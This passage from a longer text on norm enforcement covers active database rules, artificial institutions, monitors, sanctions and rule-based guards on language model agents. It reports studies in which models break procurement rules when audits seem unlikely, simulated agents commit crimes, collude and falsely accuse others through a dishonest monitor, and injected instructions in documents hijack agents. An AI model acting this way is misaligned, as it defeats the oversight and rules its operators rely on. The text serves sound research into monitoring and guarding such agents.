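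Paton and Díaz, in *Active Database Systems*, give the example of a railway that wants to add coaches when a train has few seats left a month before departure. The railway could put the check into every booking program, but the policy would then be repeated in many places. It could also query the database at intervals, but frequent queries add load, and infrequent ones may come after the railway has turned customers away. An active database stores the policy once, as a rule, and applies it whenever a booking changes the data. McCarthy and Dayal (1989), in *The Architecture Of An Active Data Base Management System*, describe the HiPAC project, which proposed ECA rules for this purpose. Most commercial databases now have a version of them. PostgreSQL's triggers, described in *Overview of Trigger Behavior*, run functions automatically before or after someone inserts, updates or deletes data.

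Naming the event lets a designer treat the same condition differently depending on its cause. In another of Paton and Díaz's examples, an investor should hold no more than 10% of its portfolio in any one stock. One rule can block a purchase that would exceed the limit. If a rise in the share price takes the holding over the limit, nobody has done anything wrong, and a second rule just warns the portfolio manager. A production rule would respond the same way to both.

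### One firing, step by step

F1, the prohibition on paying more than 200 euros without approval, could become this rule:

```
on   payment_request(C, X)
if   X > 200 and not approved(C)
do   instead notify_manager(C, X)
```

Paton and Díaz divide a firing into five phases. Suppose the refund agent tries to pay claim c17 in full on Friday evening:

1. **Signalling:** the request to pay 340 euros reaches the rule engine as an event.
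2. **Triggering:** the engine finds the rules that respond to payment requests and fills in their variables, here C = c17 and X = 340.
3. **Evaluation:** the engine tests their conditions. The amount is over 200 and the database contains no approval, so the rule joins the conflict set, the list of rules ready to run.
4. **Scheduling:** the engine decides which rule in the conflict set to run first.
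5. **Execution:** the engine cancels the payment and notifies the manager. The notification may itself be an event that triggers further rules.

Without the word "instead", the payment would go through and the manager would only hear about it. The shop would have moved from regimentation to enforcement after the fact.

### When the engine tests the condition

The phases need not follow one another immediately. A database groups changes into transactions, which take effect as a whole or not at all. The coupling mode determines when the engine tests a condition relative to the transaction that caused the event.

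Suppose a program enters the payment for c17 and then the manager's approval, both in one transaction. With immediate coupling, the engine tests the condition as soon as the payment appears, finds no approval and blocks the payment. With deferred coupling, it waits until the end of the transaction, finds the approval and lets the payment through. With detached coupling, it tests the condition in a separate transaction. The payment may have taken effect by then, in which case the rule can only report or penalise it.

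Deferred rules can also miss events. Starburst, a research database, triggers rules on the net effect of a transaction. If a program inserts a payment and deletes it before the transaction ends, there is no net effect and no rule fires. That is reasonable for keeping totals correct, but if the payment violated a norm, an auditor would find no trace of the attempt in the rule log.

### Which rule runs first

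When an event triggers several rules, the engine must run them in some order. Designers can give each rule a priority number or specify that one rule must run before another. Expert systems often preferred the rule that matched the newest data or had the most complex condition, on the assumption that a more complex condition fits the case more closely. PostgreSQL runs triggers of the same kind in alphabetical order by name, so renaming one can change the outcome.

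Here are two rules that a shop might plausibly add:

```
bonus:  on  new_claim(C)
        if  customer_for_5_years(C)
        do  raise amount(C) by 10%

route:  on  new_claim(C)
        if  amount(C) <= 200
        do  mark C "no approval needed"
```

A long-standing customer claims 190 euros. In this example, the engine tests each rule's condition when that rule's turn comes. If *bonus* runs first, the amount rises to 209 euros, *route*'s condition fails, and the claim has to go to the manager. If *route* runs first, it marks the claim as needing no approval, and *bonus* then raises the amount to 209 euros. An agent that relied on the mark would break F1.

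Baralis and Widom, in *An Algebraic Approach to Rule Analysis in Expert Database Systems*, call a set of rules confluent if the final state of the database never depends on the order in which the triggered rules run. The two rules above are not confluent. But confluence does not guarantee a good result. If the engine tested both conditions before running either action, it would wrongly mark the claim in both orders.

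The order in which rules fire can also change their effects outside the database, even when the final database state is the same. Suppose one rule emails the customer that a refund is on its way and another cancels the transaction. The database ends up unchanged in either order, but if the email rule fires first, the customer is promised a refund that won't arrive. Paton and Díaz use the term "observable determinism" for the stricter property that firing order affects neither the final database state nor what the user observes.

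A program can check for confluence by comparing the rules in pairs. Two rules commute if neither can switch the other on or off and neither changes the effect of the other's action. Baralis and Widom prove that a set is confluent if every pair in it commutes. *Bonus* changes the amount that *route* tests, so this pair fails and the designer gets a warning. The check can also reject sets that are confluent. *Declarative Semantics for Active Rules* notes that no procedure can decide confluence for every set of rules, so some imprecision is unavoidable. A designer who gets a warning can set the order with priorities, but still has to work out which order the norm requires.

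### Rules that trigger rules

A set of rules terminates if every chain of rules triggering one another comes to an end, whatever the database contains and whatever change starts it. The next two rules do not have this property:

```
hold:   on  status(C, open)
        if  amount(C) > 200 and not approved(C)
        do  set status(C, waiting)

hurry:  on  status(C, waiting)
        if  less than 24 hours remain to answer C
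        do  set status(C, open)
```

*Hold* sets a claim to "waiting" if it needs the manager, and *hurry* sets a waiting claim back to "open" if its deadline is close. On Friday evening, *hold* sets c17 to "waiting", and *hurry* does not fire because almost 48 hours remain. If a clerk reopens the claim on Sunday morning, *hold* sets it to "waiting", *hurry* sets it back to "open", and the two rules keep triggering each other in a loop that a test on Friday would not have revealed.

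A triggering graph can reveal a possible loop before anyone installs the rules. Each rule is a point in the graph, and an arrow runs from one rule to another if the first rule's action can produce the second rule's event. *Declarative Semantics for Active Rules* credits the method to Aiken and colleagues. If the graph has no cycle, the rules always terminate. Here the arrows run from *hold* to *hurry* and back, so the program reports a possible loop.

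The test is conservative. It will not miss a loop, but it may raise a false alarm because it ignores the rules' conditions. Paton and Díaz give the example of a rule that inserts the number 5 whenever a number above 10 is inserted. The rule's action produces its own triggering event, so the graph contains a cycle, but 5 fails the condition and the process stops.

Baralis and Widom reduce false alarms by taking conditions into account. In their bank example, one rule sets the interest rate to 0% on accounts with a balance below 500. Another raises any rate between 1% and 2% to 2%. Both rules test and change the rate, so a simple comparison suggests that they could trigger each other forever. Baralis and Widom's algorithm works out how each rule's action would affect the other's condition. A rate that has just become 0% cannot lie between 1% and 2%, so the first rule can never activate the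 second, and there is no cycle. The algorithm would not rule out a cycle between *hold* and *hurry*, because their conditions can both be true on a Sunday.

Engines can also limit chains while they run. According to *A dynamic approach to termination analysis for active database rules*, commercial databases cap the number of recursive firings at a fixed maximum, which can halt a long but correct run. The language *I*, which *Towards Regulated Deep Learning* (García-Camino, 2019) applies to training neural networks, restricts chaining by design. Its ECA rules run only once, and only its plain if-then rules can trigger one another.

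Sensible rules can also combine badly in ways that termination and confluence don't cover. *SHACR* (2026) describes an apartment entrance with three automation rules that share a sensor. Together they leave the front door unlocked, although no single rule is the immediate cause. An auditor who read the rules one at a time would probably approve all three. A record of how the rules interacted helps. DEAR, a debugger that Paton and Díaz describe, draws a tree of alternating events and rules, which a person can use to trace a firing back to an outside request or to another rule's action.

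### Turning norms into rules

Before writing a rule for a prohibition, a programmer has to choose whether to prevent the act or punish it. García-Camino's monograph on regulating agents mentions a third option, ignoring the act's effects. In his auction example, one rule prevents agents from bidding more than they can afford. An alternative lets them bid, but if an agent wins without enough credit, the rule fines it 10% of the price and has the auctioneer restart the bidding at a higher price. The blocking rule for F1 prevents the act.

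Obligations are harder because failing to act is not an event. When the refund agent leaves a claim unanswered, nothing happens that could trigger a rule. The designer therefore has to create an event, usually with a timer. Fornara, Roshankish and Colombetti (2021), in *A Framework for Automatic Monitoring of Norms that regulate Time Constrained Actions*, translate each norm into three production rules. One of their examples is the charge for driving into central Milan, where drivers who enter between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. have 24 hours to pay 6 euros. In ECA form, the same scheme gives these rules for O1, the duty to answer within 48 hours:

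| Rule | Event | Condition | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activate | Claim C arrives | None | Create an O1 instance and set a timer for 48 hours |
| Fulfil | The agent pays or refuses C | The timer is still running | Record that the agent fulfilled O1 |
| Violate | The timer for C runs out | The database contains no answer to C | Record that the agent violated O1 |

The timer for c17 runs out on Sunday at 17:00. Some event languages have a "not" operator, which detects that something did not happen during an interval, but the engine still has to wait for the interval to end. The same three rules can express a prohibition that lasts for a fixed period if fulfilment and violation are swapped. Fornara and colleagues mention a ban on Italian libraries lending a DVD during its first two years. Lending the DVD violates the norm, and reaching the end of the period without lending it fulfils it.

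The condition of a rule that records violations is easy to get wrong. *Implementing Norms in Electronic Institutions* (García-Camino, Noriega and Rodríguez-Aguilar, 2005) translates norms into rules for the Jess rule engine. In one example, a payment obliges a store manager to deliver the goods between 3 and 15 days later. The first rule creates two more, one to start the obligation on day 3 and one to record a violation on day 15. As printed, the day-15 rule has no condition, so it would record a violation even if the goods had arrived on time. The paper's simpler example, which has only a deadline, does check for delivery.

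Even a correct check tests only what the database contains. If a colleague refuses the claim by phone and does not log the call, the engine will record a violation that never occurred. Fornara and colleagues use production rules for this step because such rules treat a missing record as evidence that nothing happened. The ontology language they use elsewhere in the system treats an unrecorded event as unknown, so it cannot be used to infer that a driver failed to pay.

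A missed deadline need not count as a violation straight away. In *Monitoring Cooperative Business Contracts in an Institutional Environment*, it first authorises the other party to react, so a customer could choose to accept a late answer. If the shop wants a sanction, the rule must be kept from firing repeatedly, because an unanswered claim remains unanswered after the fine. García-Camino's monograph includes a rule that deducts 20 euros for a missed deadline and records the deduction in a note. The rule's condition checks for this note, so the agent pays only once.

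Rules can also regiment some obligations. The language *I* has force-rules, which generate an event as if the agent had produced it. In an auction house that controls its members' accounts, such a rule could take the winner's payment without waiting for the winner to act. The shop could similarly have the engine send a refusal one minute before the deadline. O1 would then be almost impossible to violate, but the shop would refuse some valid claims.

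Exceptions depend on the firing order. Ambulances are exempt from the Milan charge, and Fornara and colleagues express this exemption as a separate, higher-priority rule that blocks the norm before it takes effect. The designer can then add an exception without rewriting a norm that agents may already be using, but if the priorities were wrong, ambulances would be charged. They tested the scheme with a Java prototype, for which they translated the norms by hand, and they report no running times.

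### The split payment

Like the ν-BDI version of F1, the blocking rule tests each payment separately, so the agent could exceed the limit on a claim by paying 200 euros and then 140. To close the gap, the rule has to add up the payments already made:

```
on   payment_request(C, X)
if   paid_so_far(C) + X > 200 and not approved(C)
do   instead notify_manager(C, X)
```

| Request | Already paid on c17 | Test on the single payment | Test on the total |
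|---|---|---|---|
| 200 euros | 0 | 200: allowed | 200: allowed |
| 140 euros | 200 | 140: allowed | 340: blocked |

The new rule works only if `paid_so_far` is up to date. If both requests arrive before the database has recorded either payment, the engine computes 0 + 200 and 0 + 140 and allows both. The shop has to process requests on the same claim one at a time or also count pending payments. The total also restarts at zero for each claim, so a second claim for the same broken item would get around the limit.

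Any norm about a total, a frequency or a sequence has this feature. A rule cannot enforce it from the current event alone, and somebody has to decide what history to keep. One option is to store a running total in the database, as above. Another is to let the engine detect composite events, which are combinations of simpler ones, such as a payment followed by the closing of the claim. Engines then differ in which earlier events they include. After payments of 200 and 140 euros, the four policies that Paton and Díaz describe would pass different data to a rule that runs when the claim closes:

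| Policy | Payments available to the condition |
|---|---|
| Recent | 140 only |
| Chronicle | 200 only |
| Continuous | 200 and 140, in two separate firings |
| Cumulative | 200 and 140 together |

A condition that adds up the payments it receives and compares the total with 200 would detect the violation only under the cumulative policy, and only after the money had gone. An auditor needs to know which policy the engine uses, because the text of the rule may be the same in all four cases. Paton and Díaz warn that keeping history can make the store of partly completed composite events extremely large.

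### Rules compared with plans

A BDI plan also has a trigger, a condition and a body, so an AgentSpeak program can look much like a set of ECA rules. But the BDI interpreter picks a single applicable plan, while a rule engine can run every rule whose condition holds. Running every rule suits norms, since a payment should pass every check that applies to it. It works less well for handling a claim, because the agent should either pay or refuse, not both.

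Rules and plans also differ in what happens when they fail. When a rule's action causes an error, most active databases cancel the whole transaction. When a plan fails, the goal behind it can remain, so the agent may try another plan. If the F1 rule blocks the payment on Friday evening, it has worked as intended, but the customer still has no answer. An agent with the goal of answering c17 can treat the block as a failed step and switch to a plan for refusing the claim or offering part of the money. A rule engine would do this only if someone had written a rule for that case. García-Camino acknowledges the same limit in an earlier version of his language, which can work out what follows from a series of events but cannot plan the events that would bring about a desired result.

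## Institutions that monitor and sanction several agents

A shop can check F1 with a single rule because it controls the database, the payment service and the agent. If the courier, the customer and the shop each run their own agent, nobody can install a norm in all of them as a belief or a goal. Criado Pacheco, in *Using Norms To Control Open Multi-Agent Systems*, concludes that the platform where the agents meet must enforce the norm. Researchers call such a platform and its rules an artificial institution.

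### What counts as a payment

F1 is about payments, but what the platform receives is a message from a bank. Before it can test F1, it needs a rule that connects the two. Such a rule is called a constitutive norm, and the philosopher John Searle gave it the general form "X counts as Y in context C". For the refund case, the context is the shop's claims process:

| Event the platform receives | What it counts as |
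|---|---|
| The bank confirms a transfer of X euros with reference C | A payment of X euros on claim C |
| The manager, while logged in, presses "approve" on claim C | Approval of claim C |
| The agent emails the customer a refusal | An answer to claim C |
| The system emails the customer that the claim has arrived | Nothing, so O1 is still unfulfilled |

According to *Governing Governance*, Searle argues that duties attach to the status Y and not to the bare event X, so an institution without counts-as rules has no duties.

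The same norm can apply to different things in different contexts. *Ontological Aspects of the Implementation of Norms in Agent-Based Electronic Institutions* (Grossi, Aldewereld and colleagues, 2005) uses the example of data protection. Lawmakers deliberately keep the term "personal data" vague so that the law can cover many situations over a long time. A hospital and a police register may then classify different information as personal data, but attach the same rights and duties to whatever they classify that way. An agent's action can therefore count as a violation on one platform but not on another with identical norms.

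Constitutive norms can also leave gaps. Suppose the refund agent sends the customer a 340-euro voucher. If no rule makes a voucher count as a payment, the agent has not violated F1, although the shop has given away as much as before. *Coupling purposes with status-functions in artificial institutions* (2021) criticises existing models for leaving out what a status is for. If the shop had recorded the purpose of a payment as "transfers value to the customer", a designer would be more likely to notice that vouchers belong under the same rule.

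### The enforcement loop

Suppose the refund agent pays claim c17 in full on Friday at 18:00, without approval. An institution that allows violations would handle the event as follows:

1. **Observe.** The bank confirms a transfer of 340 euros with reference c17.
2. **Derive institutional facts.** The transfer counts as a payment of 340 euros on c17, and the payment counts as an answer.
3. **Update the norm instances.** The instances of F1 and O1 for this claim are both in force, since the manager has not approved anything and the 48 hours are still running.
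4. **Detect.** The payment violates F1 and fulfils O1.
5. **Respond.** The institution can sanction the agent, for example by suspending its right to make payments, or repair the damage by trying to recall the transfer.

A mistake in an early step carries through to the end. If the bank's message lacks the reference number, step 2 produces no payment, and the platform later records that the agent complied with F1 and violated O1. Both records are wrong, even though every norm was written correctly.

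### Institutions that admit only permitted moves

An electronic institution regiments the interaction between agents. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) summarises the design as a specification of roles, scenes, admissible messages and transitions between scenes, kept separate from the agents' internals. A scene is a stage of the interaction with its own protocol. In a claim scene, the shop's agent might be allowed to ask for evidence, refuse the claim, pay up to 200 euros or open an approval scene with the manager. A request to pay 340 euros would become admissible only after the manager had sent an approval.

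AMELI, a platform from 2004, runs institutions of this kind. *Where Reliability Lives* (2026) points out that researchers in this tradition treated the independence from agents' internals as a consequence of the architecture, and that if they verified it at all, they did so formally.

Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, tested a similar idea on language model agents. They rebuilt Emergence World, a simulated town whose agents can talk, work and vote, but also steal, punch and set fire to buildings. They used only Grok models, because the Grok town had been the most violent in the original study. Every act is a signed entry in a shared record, and a machine-readable rule determines whether the entry is valid. When the rule excluded crimes, the system refused all 341 attempts over 18 runs. When entries were signed but no rule was enforced, crime stayed at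 its usual level, so a tamper-proof log alone did not restrain these agents.

The zero is to be expected when the software makes the listed crimes impossible. The rule cannot check what a permitted message means to its readers, so one agent could still mislead another.

### Institutions that respond to violations

JaCaMo is a platform that combines Jason agents with a shared environment and Moise, a model of organisations. It can describe norms in a normative programming language, NPL, which *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* extends with separate rules for sanctions. In the extended language, O1 could look like this:

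```
norm o1: claim(C)
   -> obligation(refund_agent, not withdrawn(C),
                 answered(C), '48 hours')
   if unfulfilled: late(C) .

sanction-rule late(C) : not outage
   -> sanction(refund_agent, fine(20)) .

norm collect: sanction(A, fine(X))
   -> obligation(supervisor, true,
                 apply_fine(A, X), '24 hours') .
```

The obligation specifies the agent, a condition that must continue to hold, the required result and the deadline. Like an obligation in ν-BDI, it can end as fulfilled or violated (here called "unfulfilled"), but it can also become inactive, which counts as neither, if the customer withdraws the claim.

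An unfulfilled obligation leads to a fine only if the sanction rule's own condition also holds, here that the shop's systems were working. The designer can therefore excuse an agent without changing the norm. The interpreter produces only the fact that a fine is due, so another part of the system has to collect it. The last norm gives that job to a supervisor. The paper's own example adds a sanction that removes a collector from the system for failing to act.

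The extended language can also describe sanctions that work as repairs. The paper's case study is a laboratory plant that fills bottles with yoghurt and other liquids. One agent estimates the flow through a valve, and another checks whether each bottle contains the right amount. If the valve agent's record of past performance falls too low, the checking agent tells it to adjust its estimate. Three violations in a row trigger the valve's self-cleaning procedure. After five, the plant agent stops sending orders to that filling station and calls for a manual repair. These responses suit software because they address likely causes of the error, such as a clogged valve. The researchers implemented the agents in JaCaMo but had not yet run them on the physical plant.

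### What a monitor can see, and whom to trust with it

An institution that responds to violations depends on its monitor to detect them. In their 2018 survey *Monitoring norms*, Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith found that most architectures treated the monitor as an abstract component and seldom implemented it. They name AMELI and MOISE+, a version of Moise, among the influential systems that often lacked a concrete monitor.

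A monitor is partial if two different courses of events can produce the same observations. Suppose the shop's monitor receives only the number of claims paid each day and the total amount. It cannot distinguish three payments of 180 euros from payments of 340, 100 and 100 euros, because both sets total 540 euros, although only the second violates F1.

The designer can pay for more detailed data or weaken the norm until the monitor can detect every violation of it. Here, the weaker norm could be that the daily total must not exceed 200 euros times the number of claims paid, leaving aside approved claims. The monitor can always check this, and a total above 600 euros for three claims proves that at least one payment was too large. However, the 340-euro payment in the example then becomes acceptable. In very large systems, checking everything may be infeasible, and the designer may have to settle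 for detecting violations with some probability.

An outside monitor can observe messages and transfers but not deliberation. It could not enforce a norm that the refund agent must consider the courier's report before refusing a claim, because checking compliance would require access to the agent's internals.

A central monitor is simple, but it is a single point of failure and an attractive target, since all the data passes through it. Several monitors can share the work, but this requires extra messages and slows detection. If the agents monitor one another, each has to do extra work, and some have reasons to report inaccurately. Dastani and colleagues list this as an open problem.

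Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested what happens when the monitor is dishonest. They divided the town's agents among three organisations and let one of them host the central record. With an honest host there were no crimes. When the host cheated, it let through 71 crimes by its own agents, upheld none of the 42 complaints against them and upheld all 55 of its false accusations against others. The victims kept filing reports to no effect, and no agent proposed removing one of the host's agents, although the rules allowed it. When every organisation checked the record for itself, the same forms of cheating produced no crimes and no false convictions in ten runs. The researchers had designed the protocol they were testing, and the agents had no means of attacking it, so the result does not show how well the protocol would resist a determined opponent.

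### How large a fine has to be

Suppose an agent gains 50 euros from a violation, the institution detects it with probability p, and the fine is 200 euros. A risk-neutral agent, which cares only about the average outcome, expects to gain 50 − 200p:

| Probability of detection | Expected fine | Expected gain from violating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 20 | 30 |
| 0.25 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 80 | −30 |

A 200-euro fine deters an agent that gains 50 euros from a violation only if the probability of a sanction is above 50/200, or 0.25. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give the general condition that the probability of a sanction times its size must be at least as large as the gain. If the institution also takes back the 50 euros whenever it detects the violation, the threshold falls to 50/250, or 0.2.

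False alarms further raise the detection probability p needed to deter violations. If the institution wrongly fines compliant agents with probability q, a compliant agent expects to lose 200q euros, so p must exceed q by more than 0.25. With p at 0.30 and q at 0.10, an agent expects to lose 10 euros by violating the norm and 20 by obeying it.

The probability also has to account for every step up to the collection of the fine. In the simulated town, when victims could file a report from anywhere, witnesses alone proved 42% of reports, while the shared record proved 92%. If victims reported half of all violations, the overall probability would be 0.21 with witnesses and 0.46 with the record. A fine of 200 euros would deter violations only at the higher probability.

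### Agents that do not weigh expected costs

This calculation predicts an agent's behaviour only if the agent makes it, or acts as if it did. A plain AgentSpeak agent whose plans do not mention fines will repeat a violation however large the fine is. A ν-BDI agent will respond if its designer includes the fine as a penalty in its utility formula. Otherwise, the fine can change the agent's behaviour only if its owner notices the bill and changes the program.

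Language models respond differently to information about audits and fines. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve models as a company's purchasing assistant. A regulation required certified suppliers, the cheapest of which charged 5,200 dollars, while the cheapest uncertified one charged 2,800. With a firmly worded rule and no mention of a penalty, ten models complied every time. When the models were also told that an audit was unlikely and the fine was 2,400 dollars, Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34% and Gemma 4's from 100% to 48%, while five models still complied every time.

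A model that weighed costs would break the rule here, because the expected cost of an unlikely 2,400-dollar fine is less than the 2,400 dollars that breaking the rule saves. But such a model should comply when a 7,200-dollar fine is likely. Gemini complied in only 18% of trials under that threat when the rule was worded as optional. The wording influenced Gemini in a way that the economic theory of deterrence does not account for.

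In the simulated town, sanctions had no visible effect on the agents that received them. In one study, one agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions, and the median time from a sanction to the sanctioned agent's next crime was one hour of game time. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports a similar failure in a game where players contribute tokens. Letting players punish one another raised people's final contributions by about twelve tokens but slightly lowered those of the simulated players. By contrast, *Law in Silico* (2025) finds that simulated crime rates fell steadily as the punishment described to the model became more severe.

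The best evidence that sanctions can work on language model agents comes from Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues. In their experiment, two firms repeatedly decide how much of two products to make, and they can raise profits by each taking one product. A detector with fixed thresholds looks for signs of this division. A separate controller then issues a warning, fines the firm between 35% and 100% of the round's profit or, as a last resort, suspends it. Firms can return to good standing if the market recovers. Across 90 runs per condition, severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without rules, 44.4% with a written ban in the prompt and 5.6% with enforcement. The controller imposed 427 fines and only 12 suspensions.

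These firms had instructions to maximise profit, which the fines reduced, while the main offender in the town had a prompt that encouraged crime. That difference could explain much of the disagreement, although neither experiment tested it. The firms also received a notice every round with their status and advice on how to recover, and the advice may have caused some of the improvement.

A designer who does not know how an agent will respond to a fine can restrict its actions instead. Suspending the refund agent's access to the payment service stops it from making further payments, whether or not it has a goal of avoiding suspension.

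### A reinsurance model

*Norm-Governed Multi-Agent Decision-Making in Simulator-Coupled Environments* (Dong, 2025) models a reinsurer, a company that insures insurers, as a team of language model agents that read contracts, simulate disasters, set prices and check capital. In one example, the reinsurer considers covering up to 100 million dollars of an insurer's losses above the first 50 million. The pricing agent proposes terms. The capital agent replies with a constraint, because in a severe scenario the reinsurer's capital would fall below the required level, and the portfolio agent objects that the company already carries too much coastal risk. The pricing agent revises its offer until the capital and portfolio agents accept it, and a governance agent checks that the team's conclusions are consistent.

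In the formal model, norms are hard limits. If F is the set of permitted combinations of a state s and a joint action a, the agents' policies must satisfy

Pr[(sₜ, aₜ) ∈ F for all t] = 1

so the probability of ever leaving the permitted set is zero. Dong sketches a proof that any set of policies can be made compliant by replacing each forbidden action with the closest permitted one. For the refund agent, that could mean paying 200 euros whenever it tries to pay 340, which keeps to F1 but may not be what anyone would have decided. A second sketch shows that negotiations end in a stable, permitted outcome, but it assumes that they end and that the governance agents eventually catch every forbidden proposal.

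Dong tested the team on 500 synthetic contracts, using three random seeds. Lower figures are better:

| System | Variation in price | Errors in reading contracts | Cases sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| One language model | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Team without governance | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Full team | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

The team without its governance agents read contracts slightly less accurately than a single model, so dividing the work among specialists did not by itself improve accuracy. The last column is harder to interpret because the version without governance also lacked the agent that decides when to involve a person.

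The experiment did not test the hard limits. The capital, portfolio and governance agents enforced these limits by following their prompts. Dong reports that the team without governance occasionally broke capital or portfolio limits, but the paper gives no violation rate for any of the four systems and tests no sanctions.

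## Event-condition-action guards on language model agents

In Dong's reinsurance team, the limits on capital were instructions in the agents' prompts, so no program blocked forbidden decisions before they took effect. A guard is a program that does this. A language model's choices vary from run to run, but the model only produces text. To pay a customer, it has to produce a tool call, a structured request such as pay(c17, 340), which ordinary software then carries out. That software can test the request first, so a tool call is a natural event for an ECA rule. To apply F1, the rule needs only the amount and the manager's approval.

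### AgentSpec

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, designed a small language for such rules. A rule has a trigger, a list of predicates and one or more enforcement actions, which correspond to the event, condition and action of an ECA rule. F1 could look like this:

```
rule @f1
trigger pay
check
  over_200
  !approved
enforce
  user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". A trigger can be a planned tool call, a change in the agent's surroundings or the agent's attempt to finish its task. Each predicate is a Python function, and the rule takes effect only if every predicate in the list holds.

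In the formal definition, a run of the agent is a trajectory, a sequence of states linked by actions:

s₀ –a₀→ s₁ –a₁→ s₂ … → sᵢ

Before the agent carries out its next action aᵢ, AgentSpec evaluates the predicates on the user's request and the trajectory so far. If a rule applies, its enforcement actions change how the trajectory continues. For the 340-euro payment, the four kinds of enforcement would work as follows:

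- `stop` replaces the payment with the action that ends the task.
- `user_inspection` asks a person, and the payment goes ahead only if that person agrees.
- `invoke_action` runs an action that the rule's author chose in advance, such as notifying the manager.
- `llm_self_examine` tells the model which rule its plan violates, and the model plans something else, perhaps a refusal.

In Wang and colleagues' example, a bank transfer, the user owns the money. The refund agent's user is the customer, so the shop would have to make sure that `user_inspection` prompts the manager instead.

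O1 fits the language less well. When the agent tries to finish, a rule could check that the claim has an answer. But if the agent just waits for the manager, it never tries to finish, so the shop would still need a timer.

Wang and colleagues connected AgentSpec to LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, and tested hand-written rules in three domains. A coding agent received 750 risky instructions, 30 in each of 25 categories, and tried to run code for 422 of them. The rules flagged 333 of these programs, or 79%. The paper reports over 90%, which holds only if two categories are excluded because the agent's programs in them turned out not to contain the fault. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and let 58 of them, about one in six, through as harmless.

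A robot agent received hazardous household tasks, such as pouring water onto a laptop. Without rules, it completed up to 79% of the tasks in a category, and with them it completed none in any of the ten categories. Its success on harmless tasks fell slightly, from 58.6% to 54.3%. In the third domain, a self-driving system with rules obeyed the law on every run of eight scenarios chosen because they involved violations. Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks, so these results show that the rule language can express known risks but provide little evidence about risks that nobody has described.

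Evaluating the predicates took 1 to 3 milliseconds, while an average run of the agent took 10 to 25 seconds. The time for human inspection depends on the person, and for claim c17 it runs from Friday evening to Monday morning.

Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's model o1 write rules. Its rules caught 87% of the risky programs and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. Some rules were too narrow, such as one that protected only the files named in its examples, and others were too broad. A rule meant to prevent damage from liquids banned all pouring, so the robot could not water a houseplant. Models have improved much since o1 and probably write better rules now. People can also find both kinds of mistake by reading the rules.

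### Policies over a graph of events

F1 depends on an earlier event, the manager's approval. An AgentSpec predicate can search the trajectory for it, but a programmer has to write that search in Python. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, build the history into the policy language. Their system, FORGE, records every message, tool call and tool result as a point in a graph, and draws an arrow from each event to any later event that may depend on it. The policy is a set of rules in Datalog, a logic language for querying databases. F1 could take three lines:

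```
Approved(e, C) :- ManagerApproval(e, C).
Approved(e, C) :- DependsOn(e, d), Approved(d, C).
Deny(a)        :- Payment(a, C, X), X > 200, not Approved(a, C).
```

The sign `:-` means "if". An event carries approval for claim C if it is the manager's approval (line 1) or depends on an event that carries that approval (line 2). Line 2 is recursive, so it can follow a chain of dependencies of any length. Line 3 blocks a large payment that carries no approval. An approval given in another agent's conversation has no effect unless it reached the agent trying to pay.

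Before each act, FORGE computes everything that follows from the rules and the graph. If `Deny` follows, FORGE blocks the act, even if another rule allows it, and returns an explanation to the agent. Datalog suits this job because its evaluation always ends and gives a single result.

One of Palumbo and colleagues' own policies closely resembles F1. In a team of five agents that investigates the side effects of drugs, one agent may query a US government database only after a supervisor has approved it in the current session. The agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 runs without FORGE and none with it. Each blocked agent read the explanation, asked for approval and tried again. The table shows this result and those of three larger tests, with the figure without the policy before the arrow and the figure with it after.

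| Test | Violations or successful attacks | Tasks completed | Average time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug safety | 40 → 0 | 15 of 15 → 15 of 15 | 59.4 s → 67.3 s |
| Airline customer service | no full count | 74.7% → 81.5% | 67.1 s → 70.7 s |
| Retail customer service | no full count | 86.3% → 87.4% | 63.8 s → 63.6 s |
| Malicious instructions in documents | 14.1% → 0.9% | 83.7% → 62.5% | 5.9 s → 7.7 s |

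The retail test is the closest to the refund case. Its agents cancel orders, exchange goods and send refunds under a long written policy, which the researchers translated into Datalog. FORGE blocked 153 calls in 1,368 runs, and 24 of the blocked calls concerned where a refund would go. Of the 131 runs with at least one blocked call, 108 still succeeded. In both service domains, the improvement came from the tasks in which FORGE blocked something. Success on those tasks rose from 39% to 70% for the airline and from 74% to 82% for the retailer, so the blocks helped agents correct their errors.

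A run can also count as successful even if the agent violated the policy. In 17 of the retail runs without FORGE, the agent looked up product data before identifying the customer, which the policy forbids. Of these runs, 13 still received full scores on the benchmark because the final state of the orders was correct.

The last row of the table shows a much larger drawback. In that test, AgentDojo, attackers plant instructions in the documents and messages that an agent reads. The policy allows an action if the user asked for it and its target comes from a trusted source. This almost eliminated successful attacks, but the agent also completed a quarter fewer ordinary tasks. A stricter policy, which forbids any consequential action once the agent has read untrusted text, cut completion to 33%. A shop could not use the stricter policy, because every claim begins with a message from a customer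 whom the shop has no particular reason to trust, so the agent could never pay anyone.

### Rules in the operating system

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, place the guard in the operating system, below the level of tool calls. A check on tool calls covers the request to start a program but not everything the program then does. The operating system handles every file, process and network connection, so a rule there applies directly to the program's effects.

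Many software projects require an agent to run the tests before it commits its changes, which means recording them in the project's history. For a project written in Python, the ActPlane rule could be:

```
kill exec "git" "commit"
  if AGENT unless after exec "pytest" exits 0
  since write "**/*.py"
```

The rule ends any attempt by the agent to commit unless the test program has finished successfully since the last change to a Python file. The word `since` is needed because a test run from before the latest edit didn't test that edit. Besides `kill`, a rule can use `block`, which refuses a single operation, or `notify`, which only sends the agent a message.

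An agent may add rules for itself and its helpers while it works, for example after finding out which command runs the tests. It cannot remove or weaken a rule it inherited, so its position resembles that of King Rex's Minister.

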